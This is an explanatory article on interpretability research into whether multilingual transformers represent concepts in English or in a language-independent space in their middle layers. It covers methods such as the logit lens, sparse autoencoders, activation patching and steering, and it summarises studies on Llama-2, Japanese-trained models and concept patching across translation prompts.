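# Language-independent and cross-modal concepts in the middle layers of transformers

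## Background on features, layers and what "shared" can mean

A large language model turns text into lists of numbers, passes them through a stack of layers and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Many models handle dozens of languages, and some also accept images or sound. Such a model might have one internal version of a concept like smallness, activated by English, French and Chinese text and perhaps by a picture, or a separate version for each. Researchers call an internal unit language-independent if it responds to a meaning in any language, and cross-modal if it responds across types of input, or modalities. Most of the evidence for such units comes from the middle layers of transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models.

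An early case was multilingual BERT, a 12-layer Google model that learned by filling in hidden words in the Wikipedias of 104 languages. Its training data didn't mark which sentences were translations of each other. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) trained it further to label Urdu words as nouns, verbs and so on, then tested it on Hindi, which has a different script. It labelled 91% of the Hindi words correctly. When it was trained on English and tested on Japanese, which has a different word order, it labelled only 49% correctly. Wu and Dredze (2019), in *Beto, Bentz, Becas*, found that the model transferred well from English on five tasks covering 39 languages in all. Later studies, reviewed in *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021), showed that transfer works even between languages with no vocabulary in common. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021)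 found something similar with images. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, they examined the neurons, or single computing units, of CLIP, an OpenAI vision system that learned from images paired with text. OpenAI's announcement, *multimodal neurons*, describes a neuron that responds to a picture of a spider, an image of the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man, drawn or in costume. Another neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and the researchers got CLIP to classify a dog as a piggy bank by activating it.

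### Inside a transformer

A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are often parts of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe what happens next in terms of a residual stream: the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads bring in information from other token positions (in a model that predicts the next token, only from earlier ones), and its feed-forward block then processes each position separately. If $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$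 and $m_\ell$ are the amounts that the attention heads and the feed-forward block add, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

The vector $h_\ell$ at one token position is a hidden state. Layers only add to the stream, so what one layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The matrix has one column per token, and a token scores high when the hidden state points in the direction of that token's column. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

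### Reading a hidden state

Nothing prevents a researcher from applying the unembedding matrix earlier, to a hidden state from the middle of the model. This is the logit lens. In the notation of *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), with $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix and LN for the normalisation step that rescales the vector before it, the lens computes

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U)$$

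The result ranks the whole vocabulary by how well each token fits the hidden state at layer $\ell$. The ranking is approximate. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information those layers depend on may never appear near the top. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method gave no plausible predictions for BLOOM, an open multilingual model, or for GPT-Neo. One source of error is that a middle layer may represent the same thing in a different direction from the last layer. The Jacobian lens, a newer variant, is designed to correct for this by first mapping the hidden state through that layer's average effect on later outputs.

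The logit lens compares a hidden state with tokens, and many concepts have no token of their own. Single neurons are not much help either, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction almost at right angles to the others. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train to recover these directions, called features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, build it from an encoder and a decoder. The encoder calculates how active feature $i$ is on a hidden state $x$:

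$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned values, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state by adding up the feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its activity, and a constant vector $b$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training minimises the sum of two penalties:

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

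The left-hand term grows with the error in the rebuilt state. The right-hand term grows with the total activity of the features, which pushes the network to describe each hidden state with only a few features. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on hidden states from halfway through Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, another to discussions of brain science. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. States reconstructed from these features accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so much of what the model computes may lie outside the dictionary. The researchers also found that concepts that appear less often in text need a larger dictionary to get a feature. For a language with little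 text in the training data, the absence of a feature may therefore only mean that the dictionary was too small.

Like an SAE, a cross-layer transcoder has sparsely active features that read the residual stream at one layer, but researchers train it to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and all later ones, rather than the hidden state it reads. Its features can therefore replace the feed-forward blocks, which allowed Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. However, on a test set without the easiest predictions, their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model gave the same next token as the original only half the time. Even matching outputs would not show that the transcoder computes them in the same way as the original model. *Cross-Layer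 Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model with known workings to show that a transcoder can rewrite a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step shortcuts, and that common sparsity penalties encourage this.

### What happens at which depth

In the usual account, early layers assemble words from tokens, middle layers represent meaning, and late layers produce output tokens in the required language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found a pattern that partly fits this account in Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model. Of the frequently active features they studied, those common to at least nine of 15 languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, and those specific to one language in the middle to late layers. Both groups appear in the middle layers,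 so the stages have no sharp borders. The stages also fall at different layer numbers in different models. Layer 10 is 83% of the way through multilingual BERT but only 10% of the way through the 96-layer GPT-3, so a share of the model's depth is more informative than a layer number.

### Changing a hidden state

Lenses and dictionaries show what information a hidden state contains. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see how the output changes.

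Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and measures the change in the output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, one prompt is about the Eiffel Tower and the other reads "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". They copied the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt at the same layer, and the model answered "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first for that hidden state and "Paris" third, so the top token did not predict the patched output. When a patch has no effect, the relevant information is at another layer or token position.

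Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden state to change the output. The vector is often a feature direction $d$ multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Steering with one feature is a narrower test than patching the whole hidden state, which transfers the topic, the language and everything else at once. However, steering can require a strength that never occurs when the model processes ordinary text.

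### Counting shared features

With a dictionary of features, we can also compare two texts by their overlap, or intersection over union, which is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on either. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to paragraphs and their translations, recording at each layer every feature active anywhere in the paragraph.

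Suppose that at some layer an English paragraph activates 200 features, its French translation activates 180, and both texts activate 95 of the same features. Then 200 + 180 − 95 = 285 features are active on at least one of the texts, so the overlap is 95/285, or 0.33. If a French paragraph on an unrelated subject activates 190 features and has 30 in common with the English one, the overlap is 30/360, or 0.08.

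The unrelated pair is the baseline. Some features are active on almost any text, so even a recipe and a court ruling share some. In the invented example, the translation scores four times the baseline, which suggests that some features follow the meaning. If the unrelated paragraph had scored 0.30, the translation's 0.33 would be very weak evidence of this. A score of 0.33 means that each paragraph shares about half of its features with the other, even though the number looks low. Overlap does not measure how strongly a feature responds or whether it affects the output.

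### Three claims about sharing

Saying that a model "shares" concepts between languages can mean that it represents the same meaning similarly in each language, that it uses the same components to process those representations, or that these components are English-aligned. English-aligned components are closer to English tokens, or more strongly connected to English outputs, than to those of other languages. Any of these three claims can be true while the other two are false. The hypothetical scenarios that follow illustrate this with prompts that ask for the opposite of "small", "petit" and "小", a case that Lindsey and colleagues studied.

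Suppose that the three prompts have similar representations, in that they produce nearly the same hidden state in a middle layer. The later layers might still compute the French answer, "grand", from a few French-only features that make up a tiny part of the vector, and do the equivalent in English and Chinese. In that case, deleting everything the three hidden states have in common would not change the answers. The common part could also be equally far from the tokens "small", "petit" and "小".

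How similar two languages appear also depends on the measure. Pires and colleagues averaged multilingual BERT's hidden states over each sentence in 5,000 translation pairs and found that the two languages occupied different regions of the space. They then calculated the average shift from English to German and added it to each English sentence's vector. In all but the lowest layers, the nearest German sentence was the correct translation more than half the time. Raw distance would have understated how similar the two languages' representations were. The experiment does not show whether the model uses that correspondence.

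A model can use the same components to find the opposite in all three languages even when its hidden states differ greatly. Script, grammar and neighbouring words might account for nearly all of each hidden state, so comparing whole vectors would show little similarity, even if all three had a small component along the same direction for smallness. If the later layers work out the opposite from that direction, replacing it with the direction for heat would change all three answers to words for "cold". Only patching or steering can establish that the languages share components in this sense, and they could do so without the model favouring English.

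English alignment without the other two is less intuitive. Elhage and colleagues observed that the unembedding matrix mostly interacts with a small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions. The hidden states for "petit" and "小" could both score higher for English words than for French or Chinese ones in those few dimensions but differ in nearly all the rest, with French features producing one answer and Chinese features the other. A logit lens would then show English words on both prompts. It would also show them if the model had a single concept of smallness that belonged to no language, because the lens always returns some token, and in a model trained mostly on English text the nearest one may well be English.

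## English words in the middle layers of Llama-2

When Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023, translates a French word into Chinese, the logit lens shows an English word in the middle layers, even though the prompt contains no English. There are two main explanations. The model may translate its input into English, work out the answer in English, and then translate that into the output language. Or its middle layers may represent concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English words than to others, because the model was trained on so much English. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes researchers on both sides. Both explanations predict English words under the logit lens, so other evidence is needed to distinguish them.

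Much of the debate goes back to *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024). The paper set out to test a popular belief, found in a news article, that a chatbot "thinks in English" and translates into Estonian at the last moment.

### Prompts with one correct answer

English made up 89.7% of Llama-2's training text. Chinese made up only 0.13%, but that is still 2.6 billion of the two trillion tokens, enough for the model to handle simple Chinese prompts. Wendler and colleagues used all three sizes of the model, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers, respectively.

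Many tokens belong to several languages, such as "an", which is common in English, French and German. The researchers therefore needed prompts whose next token was obvious and belonged to only one language. This was easiest in Chinese, where many words are a single token. They searched Llama-2's vocabulary for single-token Chinese words whose English translation is also a single token, and used 139 of them, mostly nouns.

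For each prompt, they applied the lens at every layer to the hidden state of the last token, from which the model predicts its answer. They recorded the probabilities of the correct Chinese word and its English translation each time. These can add up to less than 1 because other tokens can also have some probability.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" repeats the experiments with 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Many of these words take several tokens, so the paper adds up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin the word. It leaves out words that start with the same token as their English translation, such as French "photographier" ("photograph").

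The model performed three tasks. In the translation task, it saw four words with their translations and had to translate a fifth. The repetition task had the same layout, but the model only had to copy the word. In the cloze task, it had to supply the missing word in a description of, for example, something that people give as a gift and that grows in gardens. Each description followed two solved examples.

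### From "fleur" to "flower" to "花"

One translation prompt lists the French words for virtue, seat, snow and mountain with their Chinese equivalents, and ends with "fleur" and an opening quotation mark for the answer. Llama-2-7B correctly continues with "花". In the early layers, the logit lens returns no word that fits. In later layers it ranks the English word "flower" first, and "花" replaces it only near the final layer.

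The averages for the translation and cloze tasks followed the same course in all three model sizes. In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor the English one had any noticeable probability. English then rose sharply around the middle and fell again, while Chinese grew slowly, overtook it and jumped in the last five layers. For the 80-layer model translating into Chinese, Wendler and colleagues distinguish three phases:

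| Layers | Share of depth | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Token energy | More probable word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 0–50% | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 50–88% | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | 88–100% | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the vocabulary. Fourteen bits is equivalent to an even choice among about 16,000 of Llama-2's 32,000 tokens, so we learn almost nothing from the lens in the first half of the model. One to two bits is equivalent to an even choice among two to four tokens.

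The researchers also mapped hidden states and tokens together, placing each hidden state close to the tokens that the lens makes probable. English and Chinese words formed separate clusters. When the model translated from German into Chinese, its hidden states passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. This suggests that the middle layers favour English tokens in general, not only the correct English word.

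The main exception was Chinese repetition, where the Chinese word rose in probability alongside the English one. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the English phase shrinks when a language's words have their own tokens. All the Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. Their test on Estonian casts doubt on this explanation, because Estonian also overtook English in the middle layers on the repetition task, even though only one of the 99 Estonian words was a single token. Copying a word may require less of whatever produces the English phase. Mistral-7B, a model from a different developer, gave the same results as Llama-2.

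### How much of a hidden state concerns the next token

The lens does not detect any part of the hidden state that is orthogonal to all the token directions, although later layers can still use that part.

Wendler and colleagues measured how closely a hidden state lines up with the tokens and called the result token energy. Let $u_t$ be the direction of token $t$ in the unembedding matrix and $v$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The token energy $E$ of a hidden state $h$ is then

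$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t} \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

The numerator is the average squared cosine between the hidden state and a token. A squared cosine is 1 for vectors along the same line and 0 for vectors at right angles. The denominator is the same average for pairs of tokens, so $E$ would be 100% for a hidden state that lines up with the vocabulary as well as a typical token does. The measured $E$ is 20%, so $E^2$ is 0.04, which means the hidden state's average squared cosine with the tokens is only 4% of the average between pairs of tokens.

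Token energy stays at about 20% for the 30 layers in which English leads, and rises only when Chinese overtakes it. If the model had finished translating "fleur" into "flower" and then started again from the English word, we would expect the hidden state to resemble an output token somewhere around the middle layers, and token energy to peak while English leads instead of staying low.

Wendler and colleagues propose a different account, in which the first 40 layers assemble words and context, and their hidden states have little to do with output tokens. From layer 41, the hidden state represents a concept and lies near all the words that could express it. English words are the nearest because so much of the training data was English. The hidden state also holds context and the language of the answer, which keeps token energy low. The last ten layers discard whatever the next token doesn't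 require and move the hidden state towards the word in the target language. On this view, English is a pivot in a semantic sense, since the concepts are biased towards English.

The geometry fits this account but doesn't prove it. Low token energy shows that most of the hidden state is something other than a prediction of the next token, but not what it is. An English word stored beside a large amount of context could also produce low token energy. The researchers also only observed the hidden states, though the same group later changed them with activation patching.

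### The case for decisions in English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that models make their key decisions in a representation space closest to English. They had four models write whole sentences, which can continue in many ways, in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. Developers trained Aya-23-35B on 23 languages, Llama-3.1-70B on eight, Mixtral-8x22B on five and Gemma-2-27B, officially, on only English.

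In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat sailing smoothly on the water. The lens showed "water", "lake" and "sun" in English before the model wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". Grammatical words such as "du" and "le" had no English stage. In a Dutch sentence, the lens showed "growing" several tokens before the model wrote "kweken", the Dutch verb for it.

To measure how often models route words through English, the researchers had each model write 720 sentences. GPT-4o then compared every word with the English words that the lens found in the model's layers, and an exact translation or close synonym counted as routing through English. For Mandarin, the share of words routed through English was 71% in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya, which had the most training languages. Nouns and verbs were often routed through English, but in Llama and Aya,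 prepositions, articles and conjunctions seldom were.

The contrast between kinds of words is evidence against literal translation. A model that first composed the sentence in English would presumably produce "the" before "le". A concept space near English explains the pattern more easily, because "lake" names a concept while "le" mostly serves French grammar. The percentages are hard to interpret alone because the researchers only looked for English words. We can't compare the results with, say, how often German words appear while a model writes Dutch.

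Their steering experiment is better evidence for their own view. For each of 72 target words, such as "animal" or "love", they had sentences in five languages. They averaged the hidden states for sentences containing the word, then subtracted the average for contrasting sentences (for "love", sentences about hate). The resulting vector should push the model towards the topic. A second vector kept the output in the intended language. They counted steering as a success if the model used the target word without stuttering or writing nonsense.

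Steering vectors computed from English sentences generally worked better than vectors from the language the model was writing in. Steering succeeded in 20–40% of the layers, and English vectors were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. Vectors for the same topic in different languages were similar but not identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Schut and colleagues argue that in a truly universal space, vectors from every language would work equally well.

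Even in a language-independent space, where English and German share a direction for "animal", a German vector could steer less well because English sentences may give a cleaner estimate of that direction. The models have seen far more English, and English splits into fewer tokens. In Llama-3.1-70B, the target words averaged 1.39 tokens in English and 2.12 in German. An English vector can also steer a Dutch sentence, which means that the later layers respond to much the same direction in both languages.

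Another of their experiments supports a shared representation more directly. They took the hidden states for "the capital of Canada" in English and Dutch and mixed them in varying proportions. Suppose that each one is the sum of a vector for Ottawa and a vector for the language. A mixture with a share $\alpha$ of Dutch is then

$$h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\,h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\,h_{\text{English}}$$

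The models' behaviour roughly fit a pattern in which the city stays the same and only the language varies. Their accuracy on the mixtures generally lay between their accuracies in the two languages. The proportions affected which language they answered in, though they answered most often in English. This favours the view that the models can separate a concept from its language but are biased towards English.

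Part of the disagreement is about what "universal" means. Schut and colleagues call a space universal only if no language has an advantage in it, and English already has one in the concept space that Wendler and colleagues describe. Schut and colleagues also point out that the earlier tasks have a single correct token, while their own tasks let the model choose among several. They add that a model might store a concept in one form and use another when it writes.

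### Separating the model's English from the lens's

Some of the English may come from the logit lens. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, read the same hidden states with the logit lens, the tuned lens (which learns a correction for each layer so that it predicts the final output) and a statistical model of where each language's hidden states lie. On prompts that involved no English, the logit lens gave English much more probability than the other two methods did. For models with moderate multilingual ability, such as Llama-3.1, the gap was widest between 50% and 75% of the model's depth.

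The tuned lens and the statistical model can also bias the result. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because its training pushes it towards the language of the final answer. The statistical model learns from texts labelled by language, so it may class a hidden state as French even if the nearest word is English. Fitted lenses also depend on the text that researchers fit them to. Still, a strong English reading from the logit lens alone is weak evidence that the model is working in English. Bayazit and colleagues also repeated the single-word translation test without English as a source or target. English competed strongly in Llama-2-7B, less strongly in Aya-23-8B and least in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three.

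Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, separated the English signal from the content with a patching experiment. They looked for sentences that a model translates well between one pair of languages but badly between another. They then copied the hidden state at the last token of the successful prompt into the failing prompt, one layer at a time. Their main model was Google's 34-layer Gemma-3-4B.

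When the successful prompt asked for English and the failing one asked for another language, copying a state from the successful prompt into the failing one had almost no effect before layer 15. At layer 16 (47% of the depth), the copied state switched the output to English and raised the score for similarity to the correct English translation by 28.5 points. A state from a prompt about an unrelated sentence raised it by the same amount, so the copied state carried "English" but nothing about the sentence. A state from a prompt about the same sentence did better only from layer 17, with a gain of 36.1 points against 31.8. Other target languages were settled only around layer 24 (71% of the depth). The order was the same in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B.

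If the model translated the sentence into English, we would expect language and content to arrive together, as English words. A general signal for English that comes before the content better fits the account in which the model has a default language and the meaning is separate from it. The signal is also consistent with the English cluster on Wendler and colleagues' map. However, Qian and Scherrer changed only the last token position, so they can't rule out that the model had already translated something at earlier positions.

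### Models trained mainly on Japanese

If the nearest language depends on the training text, it should change when the text does. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with three models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Only 0.1% of Llama-2's training text was Japanese. Swallow is Llama-2 trained on another 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on equal amounts of English and Japanese.

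The researchers used 166 words with translations in English, French, Japanese and Chinese. A word's first token isn't enough to tell Japanese from Chinese, because words such as 原則 and 原则 ("principle") begin with the same character. The researchers therefore calculated the probability of the whole word at each layer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.

On Japanese cloze questions, Llama-2's middle layers used English. Swallow's middle layers gave noticeable probability to both languages, and in LLM-jp English was almost absent. *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found broadly the same contrast in models for Chinese, French and Arabic. One exception was Lucie, a French model that sometimes favoured English words, possibly because French and English share many spellings. These results show that the middle layers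 of language models don't have to use English. They are consistent with both explanations, however, since a model could also translate into Japanese.

Translation between French and Chinese is a more informative test, because both are minor languages for all three models. In LLM-jp's middle layers, Japanese was more probable than English when the target language was Chinese, but English was more probable when it was French. Zhong and colleagues later found that the words under the lens also tend to resemble the source language first and the target language afterwards. If the model were translating through a pivot language, the pivot would have to vary from prompt to prompt and sometimes change partway through. A concept space would not require this, because the hidden state already contains information about the source and target languages, which could determine whether Japanese or English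 words are nearest. The 2024 study also found that only a few dimensions change when the model moves to the target language, as we would expect if the representation of meaning stays the same.

The bias can affect the answer as well as the language. In *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models say, in Japanese, which month the Japanese school year begins in. The answer is April, whereas American schools usually start in September. In Llama-2, the lens showed "September" from layer 26 to layer 30, then "April", then "nine" at layer 36, and finally the correct answer, the Japanese character for four. Swallow showed "September" and "nine" once each, and LLM-jp showed neither.

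The larger 2025 study asked 49 questions about "our country". When asked in Japanese for the country's official language, Llama-2 answered "English". Its middle layers favoured American answers to most of the Japanese questions, while the Japanese models favoured Japanese answers from earlier layers on. The lens can't have produced this just by returning the nearest English word, because an American answer such as "September" isn't a translation of the Japanese answer, "April". These results give some support to Schut and colleagues' claim that English influences decisions, and to the idea of concepts that lean towards English.

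*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models' internal predictions developed in much the same way across languages and broadly matched the pattern for English. The paper suggests that the models follow an English-centred path, but the similarity would also be expected if all the languages shared a concept space.

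Jinnai (2026), in *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, changed the language a model writes its reasoning in to see whether the language in its middle layers would change too. Jinnai started with a Swallow version of Qwen-3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This version had extra Japanese training, and Jinnai used reinforcement learning to reward it for reasoning in Japanese. The resulting model, CAT-Thinking, reasoned in Japanese on every benchmark question, even when the question was in English. Without the extra Japanese training, only six of 192 reasoning texts contained any Japanese after 15,000 training steps.

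Jinnai applied the logit lens to the first token of the reasoning and compared English tokens with non-English ones, because Japanese and Chinese share too many characters to tell apart. Qwen-3 moved to English earliest. The Swallow version and CAT-Thinking had similar curves until the last few layers, where Swallow moved towards English and CAT-Thinking away from it. This suggests that the two models largely share a middle stage and that the written language is determined late. The evidence is limited because 85% of CAT-Thinking's reasoning texts began with a question about whether it was permitted to solve the problem, so the first-token results mostly reflect the start of a stock phrase.

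## Moving concepts between translation prompts

The logit lens can show "flower" in a middle layer, but not whether the later layers use that hidden state as an English word or as a concept. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) investigated this by copying hidden states from one translation prompt into another. If a state from a German–Italian prompt about a book makes the model write the Chinese word for "book" in a French–Chinese prompt, the state must hold the concept in a form that the model can also express in Chinese.

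### Four possible answers

The prompts had the same layout as the earlier translation task for Llama-2, ending with an opening quotation mark. In the source prompt, the model had to translate German "Buch" ("book") into Italian, which is "libro". In the target prompt, it had to translate French "citron" ("lemon") into Chinese, which is "柠檬".

The researchers ran Llama-2-7B on the source prompt and saved the hidden state of the last token, the quotation mark, after one layer. They then ran the model on the target prompt, overwrote the hidden state of its last token after the same layer, and let the remaining layers continue as usual. Four answers are possible:

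| Answer | Meaning | What the copied state supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 柠檬 | "lemon" in Chinese | neither the concept nor the language |
| limone | "lemon" in Italian | only the language |
| 书 | "book" in Chinese | only the concept |
| libro | "book" in Italian | both |

If the concept and the output language always travelled together, only "柠檬" and "libro" would appear.

The researchers repeated this for 200 pairs of prompts. They counted every translation of a concept in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and left out pairs in which two possible answers could begin with the same token. Patching at layers 0 to 11 didn't change the answer from "柠檬". From layer 12 (38% of the depth), the model switched to "limone", and from about layer 16 (50%) to "libro".

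At layer 12, the last token's hidden state already determines that the answer will be in Italian, but it doesn't yet contain the concept, which later layers copy from the word "citron" earlier in the target prompt. Before layer 12, the state seems to hold little more than the prompt's format. At those layers, the researchers could patch in states from source prompts that paired random words in random languages, and so had no correct answer, without harming the translation.

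The "limone" stage was shorter in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 7B. The order may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found the opposite order when models recalled facts. In the whole-sentence translations that Qian and Scherrer studied, the content also appeared before the final target language, unless that language was English.

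The "limone" stage shows that the model can change the output language without changing the concept, but not that the concept itself is independent of language. The model might represent "Buch" as a specifically German word and translate it with a mechanism specific to German-to-Italian translation. With ten languages, such a model would need 90 mechanisms, one for each ordered pair, while a model with shared concepts would need only ten ways of turning a concept into a word, one for each language.

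### An average over five languages

To distinguish these two accounts, the researchers first had to get the model to produce the missing answer, "书". They moved the patch from the quotation mark to the last token of the word to be translated. Because the answer position reads the concept over several layers, they overwrote the state at that token from a chosen layer through the last one. They did not patch the quotation mark, so the prompt still specified Chinese.

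The model now gave "书" a high probability if the patch began at any layer from 0 to 15. Starting later has little effect because information about "citron" has already reached the answer position. *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same kind of patch to measure sharing in bilingual models, and again the concept transfers only if the patch starts early.

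This result is still consistent with both accounts, since a German–Chinese mechanism could have translated "Buch". The decisive experiment used five source prompts for the same concept, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages and Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean as output languages. The researchers averaged the hidden states from the five prompts and patched the average into the French–Chinese prompt.

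Suppose that each state is the sum of a shared vector for the concept, $z_{\text{book}}$, and a vector for the language, $z_{\ell_i}$. The average is then

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left(z_{\text{book}} + z_{\ell_i}\right) = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} z_{\ell_i}$$

Averaging keeps the concept at full strength but mixes the language vectors. If the model instead had an unrelated vector for "book" in each language, the average would contain each of them at a fifth of its strength. A mechanism that takes a German word as input would then receive a faint one with a lot of interference from the other four, so the probability of "书" should fall.

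Averaging states from prompts in several languages worked better than using a state from a single prompt in Llama 2 7B and 70B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B. To test whether averaging helped just by removing noise from the example words in each prompt, the researchers also averaged states from five German–Italian prompts with different examples. This brought no improvement. They compare the effect of several languages to a majority vote, because the model may map a word to the wrong concept in one language but is unlikely to make the same mistake in all five.

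They also tested whether the model could describe an averaged concept. In a prompt that listed words with their definitions, they patched the average in at the last word and let the model write a definition. A separate language model scored how similar these definitions were to BabelNet's. They scored about as well as, or better than, those the model wrote when it saw the word itself. States taken from translation prompts worked about as well as states taken from definition prompts, so the representation isn't specific to translation. The smaller Gemma 2 2B showed the same trends. However, all the concepts were simple, picturable things such as lemons. Dumas and colleagues suggest testing words tied to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

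One of the five source prompts in the main experiment had Chinese as its input language, so it contained the Chinese word for "book", and the model could in principle have taken that word from the average. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein et al., 2026) used a stricter design with EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model trained mainly on European languages. The averages excluded English and both languages of the target prompt. For French–English translation, they covered 42 language pairs drawn from Spanish, Chinese, Polish, Russian, Estonian, Finnish and Cantonese. The test used 398 nouns and required the whole word to be correct, not just its first token. For most language pairs, patching in the average gave the right word at least as often as ordinary translation, and this was already true early in training.

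Another experiment patched in states from a prompt that only copied an English word. If the shared concept were an English word, these states should have worked best. They did at first when the output was English, but for Russian and Chinese output they were no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes worse. This is evidence against the claim that the shared representation is English-aligned, at least in EuroLLM.

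Körner and colleagues also checked the answers by hand and found that some of the improvement did not come from better translation. For example, French "avocat" can mean "avocado" or "attorney". The model ordinarily translated it as "avocado", but with the average it gave "attorney", which the test counted as correct. It also ordinarily copied French "tour" unchanged into English, but with the average it wrote "tower". The rise in accuracy therefore overstates how much the average improves translation. However, these cases also support a shared representation, because averaging can only strengthen the "attorney" meaning if the states from Spanish, Polish and the other languages have it in common.

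### One mechanism or many

If concepts are language-independent, a model shouldn't need a separate mechanism to translate between each pair of languages. *The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) tests this prediction in three ways. It proposes that a model converts the source sentence into an interlingua, an intermediate representation that belongs to no language, and then writes the translation from it, using largely the same components that it uses within one language.

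They first tried to predict how well Llama-3.1-8B translates between 18 languages from its ability in each language alone. They measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many word sequences a translation has in common with a reference. As the measure of ability, they used accuracy on GlobalMMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions in many languages. If $l_S$ and $l_T$ are the model's accuracies in the source and target languages, the linear model predicts the score $t_{ST}$ as

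$$t_{ST} = \beta_0 + \beta_S l_S + \beta_T l_T$$

The bilinear model adds a term for the interaction between the two languages:

$$t_{ST} = \beta_0 + \beta_S l_S + \beta_T l_T + \beta_{ST}\,l_S l_T$$

The linear model explained 73.9% of the variance in BLEU and the bilinear model 74.1%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. For Aya-23-8B, both explained 51.0%. Accuracy on MultiBLiMP, which tests whether a language model assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, predicted BLEU much less well, explaining 29.4% of the variance for Llama.

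The comparison between the two equations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the interaction term has the same coefficient for every pair and so can't represent an advantage specific to, say, Spanish and Portuguese. A more informative calculation in the paper gives each language one number as a source and another as a target, then adds the two relevant numbers for each pair. This explained 93% of the variance in Llama and 88% in Aya, which leaves little to be explained by individual pairs. Even so, a model with a separate mechanism for every pair could produce the same pattern if the quality of each mechanism depended on how much text the model was trained on in the two languages.

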